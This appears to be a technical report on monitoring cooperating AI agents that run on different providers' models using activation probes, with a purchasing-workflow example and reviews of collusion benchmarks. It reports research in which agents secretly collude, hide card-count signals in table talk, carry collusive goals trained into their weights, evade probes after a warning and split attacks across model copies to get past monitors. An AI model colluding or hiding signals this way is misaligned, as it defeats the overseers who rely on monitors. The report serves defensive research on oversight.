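# Monitoring the internal states of cooperating AI agents that run on different providers' models

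## Who can see what when agents come from several providers

An AI agent is a large language model running inside software that lets it act. The model writes a plan, the software carries out the next step (a search, an email, a payment) and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats. A multi-agent system links two or more agents so that one agent's actions can change what another does next. The agents may use different models. The organisation that builds the system (the deployer) can buy access to models from several providers, the companies that train and serve them, and can also run models on its own machines.

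Joint monitoring is the attempt to monitor such a mixed system using signals from inside all of its models. Each provider can see the internal states of only its own model. The deployer is responsible for what the system does but cannot see the internal states of any model it rents.

### Monitoring text and monitoring internals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms that list step by step to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model's weights, which its developer sets during training, determine what each layer does. Anyone with the weights and the full text can therefore recompute the activations, but the text alone is not enough.

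Most monitoring of agents works on text. A second language model is instructed to flag anything suspicious in the agents' messages, their tool calls (requests to outside software, such as placing an order) and, where available, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run such a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. According to OpenAI, the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but that comparison covers only problems people had already noticed.

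White-box monitoring reads activations, usually by means of a probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the standard form, a logistic regression. Take the activations at one layer for one token, write them as a vector $h$, and compute

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a vector of the same length as $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe for deception, a developer runs the model on examples labelled honest or deceptive, saves the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the deceptive examples score high. Averaging $s$ over the tokens of a message, or taking the maximum, gives the message a score. A probe detects the one property it was trained for, and it is only as good as the labelled examples.

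It also adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out, because the model computes $h$ anyway. A separate monitoring model about as capable as the monitored one can double that cost.

At least one large provider already uses the method on its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine actions and reasoning text. Together, the classifiers and investigators use roughly 20% as much computation as the work they monitor. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at the level of its Sol model or above, and for all tool-using work by the stronger Astra. The most serious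 alerts page OpenAI's own safety, security and research teams.

Two measures are common in the literature on detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also makes it misleading, because anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms. The second measure, recall at 1% false alarms, therefore fixes the threshold so that 1% of good cases raise an alarm, and gives the share of bad cases caught at that setting.

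A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many bad cases when false alarms are kept low. If the scores of good and bad cases both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about 50% of bad cases when it wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Suppose a firm places 10,000 orders a month and ten of them are corrupt. The detector would catch five of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms, so reviewers would have to check about 21 orders for each corrupt one they find.

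### A purchasing workflow on three models

A manufacturer might hand its purchasing to three agents. A negotiating agent, on Provider A's closed model, exchanges offers with suppliers. A checking agent, on Provider B's closed model, compares each proposed deal with the budget and market prices, and approves or rejects it. A record-keeping agent enters the result in the accounts. This agent runs on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, and the manufacturer hosts the model on rented cloud machines.

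Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend considering a mix of models, because agents built on the same one tend to share blind spots. They cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So mixing vendors is a partial remedy. Reid and colleagues also describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, in which four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

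Suppose the negotiating agent accepts a price 8% above the going rate, and the checking agent, which has the market data, approves it. Every message looks like ordinary business. The two models may have made the same mistake, or the checking agent may have skipped a step. It may also be secret collusion, in which agents work together towards an end their overseer has not approved and hide that they are doing so. The messages alone may not show which explanation is right. The models' activations might help, but A holds only one model's activations and B holds only the other's.

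Under ordinary commercial terms, each party can see roughly the following. The cloud host is the company whose machines run the record-keeping model and the software that passes messages between the agents.

| | Messages | Tool calls | Reasoning text | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | All three agents | All three agents | Record-keeper in full; for A and B, whatever the provider returns, which may be a summary | Record-keeper only | Record-keeper only |
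| Provider A | Text entering and leaving its own model | Its own model's requests, and the results sent back | Its own model, in full | Its own model | Its own model |
| Provider B | Text entering and leaving its own model | Its own model's requests, and the results sent back | Its own model, in full | Its own model | Its own model |
| Cloud host | None by contract; in practice, whatever sits unprotected in its machines' memory | As for messages | As for messages, wherever the text passes through its machines | Record-keeper's, on the same footing | Record-keeper's, which are public |
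| Outside auditor | Logs that the deployer hands over | Logs that the deployer hands over | Logs, with the deployer's gaps | Record-keeper's, by rerunning the logs on downloaded weights | Record-keeper only |

The deployer can therefore run a text monitor over the entire workflow without asking anyone's permission. No one can do the same with activations. The providers also see less than their rows suggest. Provider A receives requests from a customer's account, but it may not be able to tell which of them belong to the purchasing workflow, or that some of the incoming text came from a competitor's model. Someone has to attach a common identifier to match A's signals with B's for the same order, and the deployer is the obvious choice.

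### One deployer with several vendors, or several organisations

It matters a good deal whether one organisation governs all the agents. In a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute sort multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any controls it wants. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and follow common rules, negotiated among themselves or set by a mediator such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties with no authority over both sides, so they should distrust each other by default.

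The purchasing workflow falls under singular governance, even though it involves two outside providers, because Reid and colleagues treat a vendor that runs the model and its customer as "jointly deploying one agent". That changes if a supplier answers the negotiating agent with its own sales agent. The system then includes an independently governed agent, and the failures of the federated or open tier become possible. This is close to happening. Pactum's agents already negotiate on Walmart's behalf with suppliers, who are still represented by people.

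The singular label is right for most controls, since the manufacturer can cut an agent's permissions, cap its spending or shut it down. But it overstates the manufacturer's control over white-box monitoring, because the manufacturer has no authority over the inside of the models it rents. Reid and colleagues introduce cross-organisational opacity as a risk factor only at the federated tier. They use the term for the inability to inspect another organisation's agents while they run or to join up separate logs and monitoring. The manufacturer already has this problem with activations, so their chapter on federated governance is the relevant one, even for a deployer that owns the whole workflow.

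The chapter's main point about oversight is that some failures arise from the interaction between agents, so an organisation with a perfect view of its own agents can still miss a pattern they are part of. Reid and colleagues propose a shared layer for pooling participants' data and detecting patterns across the whole population, backed by an agreement that obliges participants to report incidents to one another. They do not conclude that everyone should open their agents to inspection. To reconstruct events afterwards, they want a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log in which each participant signs the record of what its own agents did, although a signature only commits the signer to the record and does not prove that the record is true.

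They go further on collusion, arguing that the shared agreement has to make monitoring compulsory because companies can profit when their agents collude. They also argue that participants should pass their agent-level monitoring data to whoever runs the framework. Their list of controls includes interpretability techniques used to look for internal representations associated with coordinated behaviour. They assign this task to the deploying organisation, but the manufacturer could do it only for the record-keeping agent. The providers would have to do it for the other agents.

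Reid and colleagues present these controls as options that could work in principle, but practice is some way behind. In their consultations with industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations ran many agents but rarely connected them by design, and they had not yet seen a firm deliberately link different agents across several business functions.

### Hosting every model in-house

The manufacturer could avoid the problem by giving up closed models and running all three agents on open-weight models that it hosts. It could then read every activation in the workflow, train its own probes, and combine the scores without negotiating with anyone. It could still use models from different developers to avoid shared blind spots.

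Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than closed ones, and estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a firm that cannot use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

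Three months is probably at the low end of the range for open-weight models' lag. In May, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag had averaged four months since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives an October figure of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The estimate also depends on the test. The undated *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. For planning, four to eight months seems a fairer estimate than three.

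A lag in months is a poor guide to whether a model can do purchasing. The closest evidence comes from a private test of office work with spreadsheets, presentations and large sets of input files. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the predecessor of Moonshot's current model came second only to Claude Fable 5, meeting 51% of the grading criteria against 56%. It was slow, at nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than the closed Claude Opus 4.8. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models differ on tasks that take a skilled person eight to twelve hours, and that either kind will do for shorter ones. Checking an invoice against a budget takes far less than eight hours.

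A firm that hosts an open model itself also needs substantial hardware and skilled staff. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each, and even the compressed version must be spread over many data-centre chips. The hosting firm's staff must be able to extract activations and build probes, work that a provider's own staff would do for a closed model. Smaller open models are easier to run but even less capable.

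The gap would matter most to the manufacturer in the negotiating agent. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better deals when negotiating with other agents, so a weaker model could cost the firm money on every contract once suppliers use strong agents too. A compromise is to keep Provider A's model for negotiation and move the checking agent to an open-weight model. The firm could then read the internal states of two of its three agents directly, and would need cooperation from one provider instead of two.

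## Deciding whether internal signals add enough to justify sharing them

The manufacturer already has every message in its purchasing workflow. Before asking Provider A or B for signals from inside their models, it needs to know which failures those signals would reveal that its logs would not. Nearly all the research on this is about secret collusion, and it is recent. The reported detection rates are close to perfect, in large part because the probes detect the instruction to collude, which a deployer can often see in the agent's prompt.

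### A benchmark for secret collusion

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks in which some agents may be secretly working together. Its three tiers are Core, Transfer and Stego.

Core has 50 scenarios from 17 fields. Four agents discuss a case in three public rounds and then choose between two options. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver. In the collusion version, two members learn privately that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case. Their instructions are to argue for that patient on medical grounds and never mention the donor. The two agree on an approach in a private channel before the discussion starts. In the control version, all four have honest instructions. The researchers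 kept a collusion run only if both colluders voted for the target option and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of the 50.

In Transfer, the collusion takes place in six other settings, including code review, stock recommendations and a newsroom. In code review, for example, two agents might work together to get a security flaw past the reviewers.

Stego is a blackjack game named after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. One agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, and the partner bets high when the count is good. Each pair invents its own code. One pair used a question for a bad count, a plain statement for a neutral one and an enthusiastic remark for a good one. The partners' bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, so the hidden channel worked, though not reliably.

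All four agents in a run used the same open-weight model. Rose and colleagues repeated the experiment with four such models and trained a separate probe for each model on the Core runs. Each probe scores an agent from the agent's activations at the end of a public message. Five alternative methods then combine the agents' scores or activations into one score for the group. The researchers applied the probes and these methods to Transfer and Stego without retraining.

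Every model reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core. The table gives the AUROC on the other two tiers for the simplest method, which takes the highest score of any single agent, and for whichever of the five methods did best.

| Model | Transfer, highest single score | Transfer, best method | Blackjack, highest single score | Blackjack, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
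| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three Transfer settings only) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The best-method columns overstate the detectors' likely performance in deployment, because a deployer has to choose a method before seeing the results, and no method was best everywhere. Recall at 1% false alarms varied more than AUROC did. On Llama, which gave the clearest signals, the best method caught every blackjack case but only 38% of Transfer cases. These figures are rough because each tier has at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

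For a deployer with several vendors, the highest-single-score columns matter most, because that method lets each provider watch its own agent and raise an alarm without a joint score. On the three larger models, combining the agents' signals added only 0.02 to 0.04 on Transfer and almost nothing on blackjack. It added much more on GPT-OSS-20B. It also helped in a follow-up test on Transfer with eight agents instead of four, where the best method scored 0.64 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.63 for the highest single score. But the methods behind those larger gains use the agents' full activation vectors, which is straightforward only when all the agents share a model.

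Rose and colleagues also gave the blackjack transcripts to language models acting as judges. Qwen3-32B caught 1 of the 20 collusive games, and 3 when the prompt described card counting. Without a hint about what to look for, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. With a few examples of card-counting transcripts, it caught all 20 collusive games with no false alarms. The fairest comparison gives the judge examples from Core, the same material the probes trained on. In that test, Claude caught 11 of 20, again with no false alarms. Activations clearly helped, but a deployer that knows which form of collusion to look for may not need them.

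### Instruction or decision

In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude in its context, the text a model processes before it writes, and no honest agent did. This difference affects all of these results, because activations depend on the whole context, and a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. Neither step rules out this possibility, since none of those honest agents had an instruction to collude.

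Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this directly in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. They reused the 50 Core scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, mostly running Qwen3-14B, and generated 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent discussions. Their monitor receives the public messages and the activations behind them, but not the agents' prompts or private messages. Each control removes one clue that a probe might be using.

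Some of the innocent discussions contain refusers, agents that receive the same collusion instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a sentence stating that they have decided not to take part. A probe that detects only the instruction will confuse refusers with colluders, as a probe that followed Rose and colleagues' recipe did (AUROC 0.46). The usual comparison, between colluders and agents with ordinary prompts, is easy. A classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size scored 0.88 on it, but only 0.54 when separating colluders from refusers.

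Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, with refusers among its examples of innocent agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. But it could have been relying on the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts. To test this, they deleted the instruction, the refusal sentence and the private conversation from the context, ran the same messages through the model again and applied the probe to the new activations. The only remaining difference between the two groups was what the agents had written, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

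In three repeats the probe's score fell less, to 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B, so the instruction accounts for most but not all of the signal. Part of the fall may also come from the deletion itself, which gives the probe inputs unlike any in its training. Another comparison avoids that problem. The probe still flagged 59% of the episodes in which the colluders received the instruction but never acted on it, compared with 90% of those in which they did act.

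The timing of the score also matters. If a benchmark counts collusion as successful when the colluders vote for the target, a monitor that scores the episode after the vote can detect collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model. When episodes were scored before the vote, the rule detected nothing and the AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman argue that NARCBench's Core tier has this flaw. Rose and colleagues describe the timing of the Core readings inconsistently, since one appendix places them in the three discussion rounds and another at the final recommendation.

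This inflates a benchmark score, but it is useful to a deployer. If the manufacturer can still cancel an order after the agents agree on it, checking the price may catch the problem more easily than any probe. How well such a check works depends on how often honest agents produce the same outcome. In the code-review task, honest reviewers also approved some flawed changes, and the vote rule caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

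The last of these controls gives all the agents being compared the same prompt, including the collusion instruction, and lets each one choose whether to collude. In these episodes, 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. Because both groups have the instruction, a probe trained to separate them cannot rely on it and has to use traces of the decision. With the instruction deleted, this probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision.

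The free-choice probe is not yet a good monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, and 45% after the researchers added more kinds of innocent agents to its training data. Adding more examples of agents that joined in did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons. That is discouraging for a purchasing workflow, where agents mostly coordinate.

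### What a deployer's own logs would show

In Mohsin and Rahman's comparison, the best text monitor, a Mistral-Small-24B judge, caught 25% of attempts before the vote, while the stronger probe caught 86%. Much of this gap comes from a lack of evidence in the public messages. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote, and most of those attempts failed.

To estimate how well any reader of the public messages could do, Mohsin and Rahman labelled the option each message supported and trained a classifier on the labels. It caught 5% of attempts. The Mistral judge and a simple word-count classifier, which caught 20%, both did better, so 5% can't be an upper bound for text monitoring in general, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as one. The two presumably picked up cues other than the agents' stated positions.

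The text monitor in the comparison also had access to less text than the manufacturer has. The manufacturer writes its agents' prompts and carries the messages between them, so it would see both the instruction and the private deal. Even a word-count classifier caught 49% of attempts when given this text. A capable language model should do much better, and Mohsin and Rahman accept that a monitor with access to the prompts "would just see the instruction". Activations add most when the instruction or goal is not in the deployer's logs, for example when it is in the prompt of a supplier's agent or in the weights of a rented model.

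### Goals trained into the weights

To test a goal that appears in no prompt, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one version of the agents' model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on replies from agents that coordinated honestly. Agents running each version then received the same honest prompts. Those trained on the colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the others never did.

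The stronger probe, trained only on instructed agents, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored 0.991 on messages the colluders wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the target, so it was not just reacting to open advocacy. A text classifier trained on these episodes reached 0.81. This is the best evidence so far that activations contain information absent from both the prompts and the public messages.

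The probe did less well as an alarm. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the original task, it flagged every run with a collusive goal, but also 21% of runs with the honest version and 28% with the unmodified model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covers just ten scenarios, and the probe may be responding to something else the model learned from training on the colluders' replies, such as their tone.

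### Collusion that nobody requested

A deployer may worry more about agents that start colluding on their own. In an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault limits the length of their messages, so neither can check the work properly. Sometimes they approve it anyway. Rose and colleagues reproduced this with a Qwen3 model and counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Their Core-trained probes transferred only in part. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three were at chance.

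Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and reflections and found the coordination stated in only 2 of the 229 episodes. This result alone suggests that text monitoring would be nearly useless here. But on the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, Mohsin and Rahman found that a word-count classifier scored 0.89 while their probe scored 0.50, because the agents colluded openly in their messages.

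Both findings may be right. They come from different episodes, and Claude read the agents' explanations while the classifier used the conversation. A classifier can also separate two groups by their word choice even when nobody admits to anything. The figure of 2 in 229 therefore shows that explicit statements were rare, not that the text held no evidence. Rose and colleagues say they do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement.

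### Other detectors, and the lack of mixed groups

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes AcMAS, a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It averages the activations from normal runs and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. It detected injected prompts, manipulated tools and poisoned memory with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 and false alarm rates of 4% to 7%. It checks each agent separately, so a provider could run it without anyone else's data. But it appears to share the weakness of the collusion probes. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detector because its code is not public, and their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

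Agents that know about a monitor are harder to catch. According to summaries by Rose and colleagues and by Mohsin and Rahman, Das and colleagues warned colluding agents about a probe and found that it still ranked them well but caught fewer at the old threshold. Mohsin and Rahman report that recall fell from 87% to 71% after a warning, and to 55% when the prompt also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents were only prompted, and agents trained against a probe might evade it better.

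As far as their published descriptions show, none of these experiments mixed model families within one group of agents. Rose and colleagues changed the model only between runs, as did Mohsin and Rahman. Xu and colleagues explain that a mixed system would need a separate baseline for each model, but they also tested one model at a time. Mohsin and Rahman's fine-tuning test came closest to a mixed group, with some agents running on a modified version of the model that the others used.

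Rose and colleagues once applied a probe built for Qwen3-32B to GPT-OSS-120B by cutting the activation vectors to the same length. The best method scored 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs had shown the behavior the probe was meant to detect, so the score means little. The per-agent probes worked to some degree on every model tested, which gives some reason for optimism about workflows that mix models. No one knows how strong the signals would be when a GPT model colludes with a Claude model.

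### Providers' own probes

Running a probe on one's own model is a much more mature practice. OpenAI runs activation classifiers at every token on much of its internal work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is a case study on Google's models for other developers who want to use probes against misuse in production. It finds that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones. Agents build up long contexts as they work, so a provider would have to train probes for agents on inputs of similar length.

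*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI to detect when its Beam model assists with cyberattacks. With thresholds set so that at most 5% of harmless conversations would raise an alarm, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor running on the much larger Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on more than a million labelled passages. It works inside two widely used programs for serving models, and with 64 simultaneous users it reduced output by only 0.6%, though it required one extra graphics processor.

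These probes detect users who misuse a single model, and a 5% false alarm rate would be far too high for most purchasing workflows. But a provider that can score every token for cyber misuse can use the same engineering to score it for collusion, if it has a good probe. There is not yet a collusion probe that detects an agent's decision to collude at a low false alarm rate, or any published test across providers.

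### A test for the deployer

The manufacturer can measure how much internal signals add by introducing one kind of monitoring at a time. It would stage a few hundred attempts at the kinds of collusion it fears. It also needs at least a thousand honest runs for comparison, since a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only about ten false alarms in a thousand runs. The honest runs should include agents that refuse a bad instruction and agents that coordinate for good reasons. Each monitor classifies each run before the order goes out.

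The manufacturer starts with a text monitor that reads everything in its logs, including prompts and prices. It then asks each provider to run its own probe and send back only an alarm, and counts how many more cases these alarms catch. Last, it tests a joint score, which has to catch cases that both the text monitor and the separate alarms missed. It keeps the total rate of false alarms at 1% throughout, because otherwise each added monitor would look better just by raising more alarms.

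A simple calculation suggests that a joint score is worth having when each provider sees a real but weak signal. The calculation assumes that collusion raises the scores of A's agent and B's agent equally, and that the scores' random variation is independent and follows a bell curve. If the rise is two standard deviations, separate alarms catch about 48% of cases at an overall false alarm rate of 1%, while summing the scores catches about 69%. If the rise is four standard deviations, either approach catches more than 99%. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, the signals were strong, and using only the highest single score (86%) did as well as the best rule that combined several agents' scores (85%).

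Thresholds have to be set using the manufacturer's own honest traffic. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and code-review tasks, its AUROC stayed above 0.96, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues more generally for fixing the alarm rule in advance and evaluating that rule, because choices such as calibration changed, across four detection tasks, the conclusion that AUROC suggested.

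Applied to the purchasing workflow, the evidence so far suggests the following starting points.

| Risk | Where the evidence is | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email contains an instruction to accept a high price | The deployer's logs | Text monitor |
| The agents discuss a corrupt deal in their messages | The deployer's logs | Text monitor |
| Two models make the same honest mistake about a price | The order and market data | A price check before payment |
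| One provider's model has a hidden goal in its weights | That model's activations | That provider's own probe |
| A supplier's agent has a prompt that the deployer cannot see | The supplier's logs and its model's activations | A probe run by the provider of that model |
| Two agents pass signals in ordinary-looking messages | Both models' activations, or the text if the code is familiar | Text monitor and separate probes, then a joint score if both signals are weak |
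| Agents split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts | The combined record of all their actions | Text monitor over the entire workflow |

The last row draws on work by Makins and colleagues, which Mohsin and Rahman summarise. Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model and got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. A deployer that runs the whole workflow knows this and can give a text monitor the complete record.

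A price check would catch the overpriced order from the earlier example whatever its cause, and no experiment here tests whether activations can be used to distinguish collusion from a shared mistake. This manufacturer's main reason to use a joint score is that it might catch hidden signalling between agents whose individual scores are too weak to raise an alarm.

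## Combining scores from models that have different internals

A joint score has to draw on all three models in the purchasing workflow. A single probe trained on their pooled activations would not work, because one model's activations do not correspond to another's.

### Why activations do not line up

Models differ in size. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) uses six open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers and 2,560 activations per token at each layer, while Gemma-4-12B has 48 layers and 3,840. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations, but they still aren't comparable because each model develops its own coordinate system in training. A direction that signals deception in one may mean nothing in the other.

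The scale of activations also varies between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance of a single activation was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. In any simple sum, the Gemma model's values would far outweigh the Llama model's.

Each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A word may be one token for one model and three for another, so their activations cannot be matched token by token. The smallest unit the models share is the message, and probes for groups of agents usually read the activations at the end of each message.

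To combine scores from models with different internals, each provider can train a probe for its own model and report a score on an agreed scale. Alternatively, someone can translate the models' activations into a common space where one probe works for all of them.

### A separate probe for each model

Even if each provider trains its own probe on shared scenarios, as Rose and colleagues did for their models, the scores will not be comparable, because a score of 0.9 might be rare for provider A's probe and common for provider B's. Mohsin and Rahman restate each score as the number of standard deviations above the average for honest messages. This helps, but it misleads if one model's honest messages produce more extreme scores than the other's.

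A p-value avoids this problem. The provider runs its probe on $m$ honest messages and compares each new score with them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of honest scores at least as high}}{m + 1}.$$

If 39 of 1,000 honest messages score at least as high as the new message, $p$ is about 0.04. As long as new honest messages resemble the old ones, they will get a p-value of 0.04 or less at most 4% of the time in any model. With 1,000 honest messages, no p-value can fall below about 0.001, so the sample size limits how strong the evidence can be.

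Training the probe also requires examples of collusion, and some models rarely collude even when instructed to. Providers of those models might want to use a probe trained on another model.

### Borrowing a probe from another model

To translate between models A and B, a researcher runs the same ordinary sentences through both and fits a linear map $M$ from B's activations to A's. A's probe $w_A$ can then score B's activations $h_B$ as $w_A \cdot (M h_B)$, plus a constant. The sentences need no labels, but someone must have access to both models' activations for them.

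*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each new message by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred anchor texts, which avoids fitting a map between models. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers in the same order, whatever its width or depth, and each provider can compute the numbers for its own model.

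An early study of models within one family, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), reports that features transferred between two sizes of the Pythia model supported probes almost as good as the larger model's own, once the probes were retrained. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) later compared models from different families. Linear maps fitted on only 128 texts matched a text's activations in one model to the same text's activations in another 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. However, matching texts is easier than monitoring behaviour, and how well a probe transfers depends heavily on what it detects.

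| What the probe predicts | AUROC, model's own probe | AUROC, transferred probe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is unsafe | 0.98 | 0.97 | Alpman and Altun |
| The right answer to a general-knowledge question | 0.96 | 0.96 | Bakker and Louizos |
| The right answer to a question that invites a common misconception | 0.89 | 0.73 | Bakker and Louizos |
| Whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.82 | 0.62 | Alpman and Altun |

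The last row is the closest to collusion, because the label depends on what the model does. Part of the loss arises because the models gave in to users on different prompts, so one model's labels were a poor guide to another's behaviour, and a better map would not fix that. The test was small, with 32 claims and four models. With a simpler probe, based on the difference between the two classes' average activations, the drop was from 0.78 to 0.71.

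None of these studies transferred a collusion probe. Existing collusion probes mostly detect the instruction to collude, and that signal may well transfer because the instruction is a property of the text. The decision to collude is more like the last row of the table. If only the instruction signal transfers, a transferred probe would detect something a deployer can often find in its own logs.

Alarms built on transferred probes would also work less well than you would expect from the headline transfer figures. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC, but only 65% to 79% of the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 before transfer and keeps 72% of that distance. If scores follow bell curves, its AUROC falls only to 0.91, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm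 rate falls from 63% to 34%.

Alpman and Altun conclude that retraining on the new model is usually better when the original training texts are available. This favours training separate probes on shared scenarios for the purchasing workflow. A borrowed probe makes sense as a stopgap, for instance when a provider has just released a model and has no examples of it colluding.

### Testing for an unknown group

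Once the scores are on a common scale, the monitor has to combine them into one verdict without information about which agents might be colluding. Rose and colleagues' statistical framework, HELIOS, tests the null hypothesis that no agents collude against the alternative that some group of at least two does. With $n$ agents there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible groups, so the purchasing workflow has four (three pairs and the trio).

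If the monitor knew which group to suspect and how colluders score, the best test would be the likelihood ratio $p_G(x)/p_0(x)$. Here $x$ is the list of the agents' scores, $p_G(x)$ is how likely those scores are if group $G$ colludes, and $p_0(x)$ is how likely they are if nobody does. HELIOS offers two ways to deal with not knowing the group. The generalised likelihood ratio takes the most incriminating group, and also fits any unknown parameters $\theta$, such as how far collusion raises a score:

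$$\Lambda_{\text{GLR}}(x) = \frac{\max_G \max_{\theta} p_G(x \mid \theta)}{\max_{\theta_0} p_0(x \mid \theta_0)}.$$

The alternative is to average over the groups, giving each the same weight if nothing is known about which is likelier:

$$\Lambda_{\text{mix}}(x) = \frac{1}{2^n - n - 1} \sum_G \frac{p_G(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

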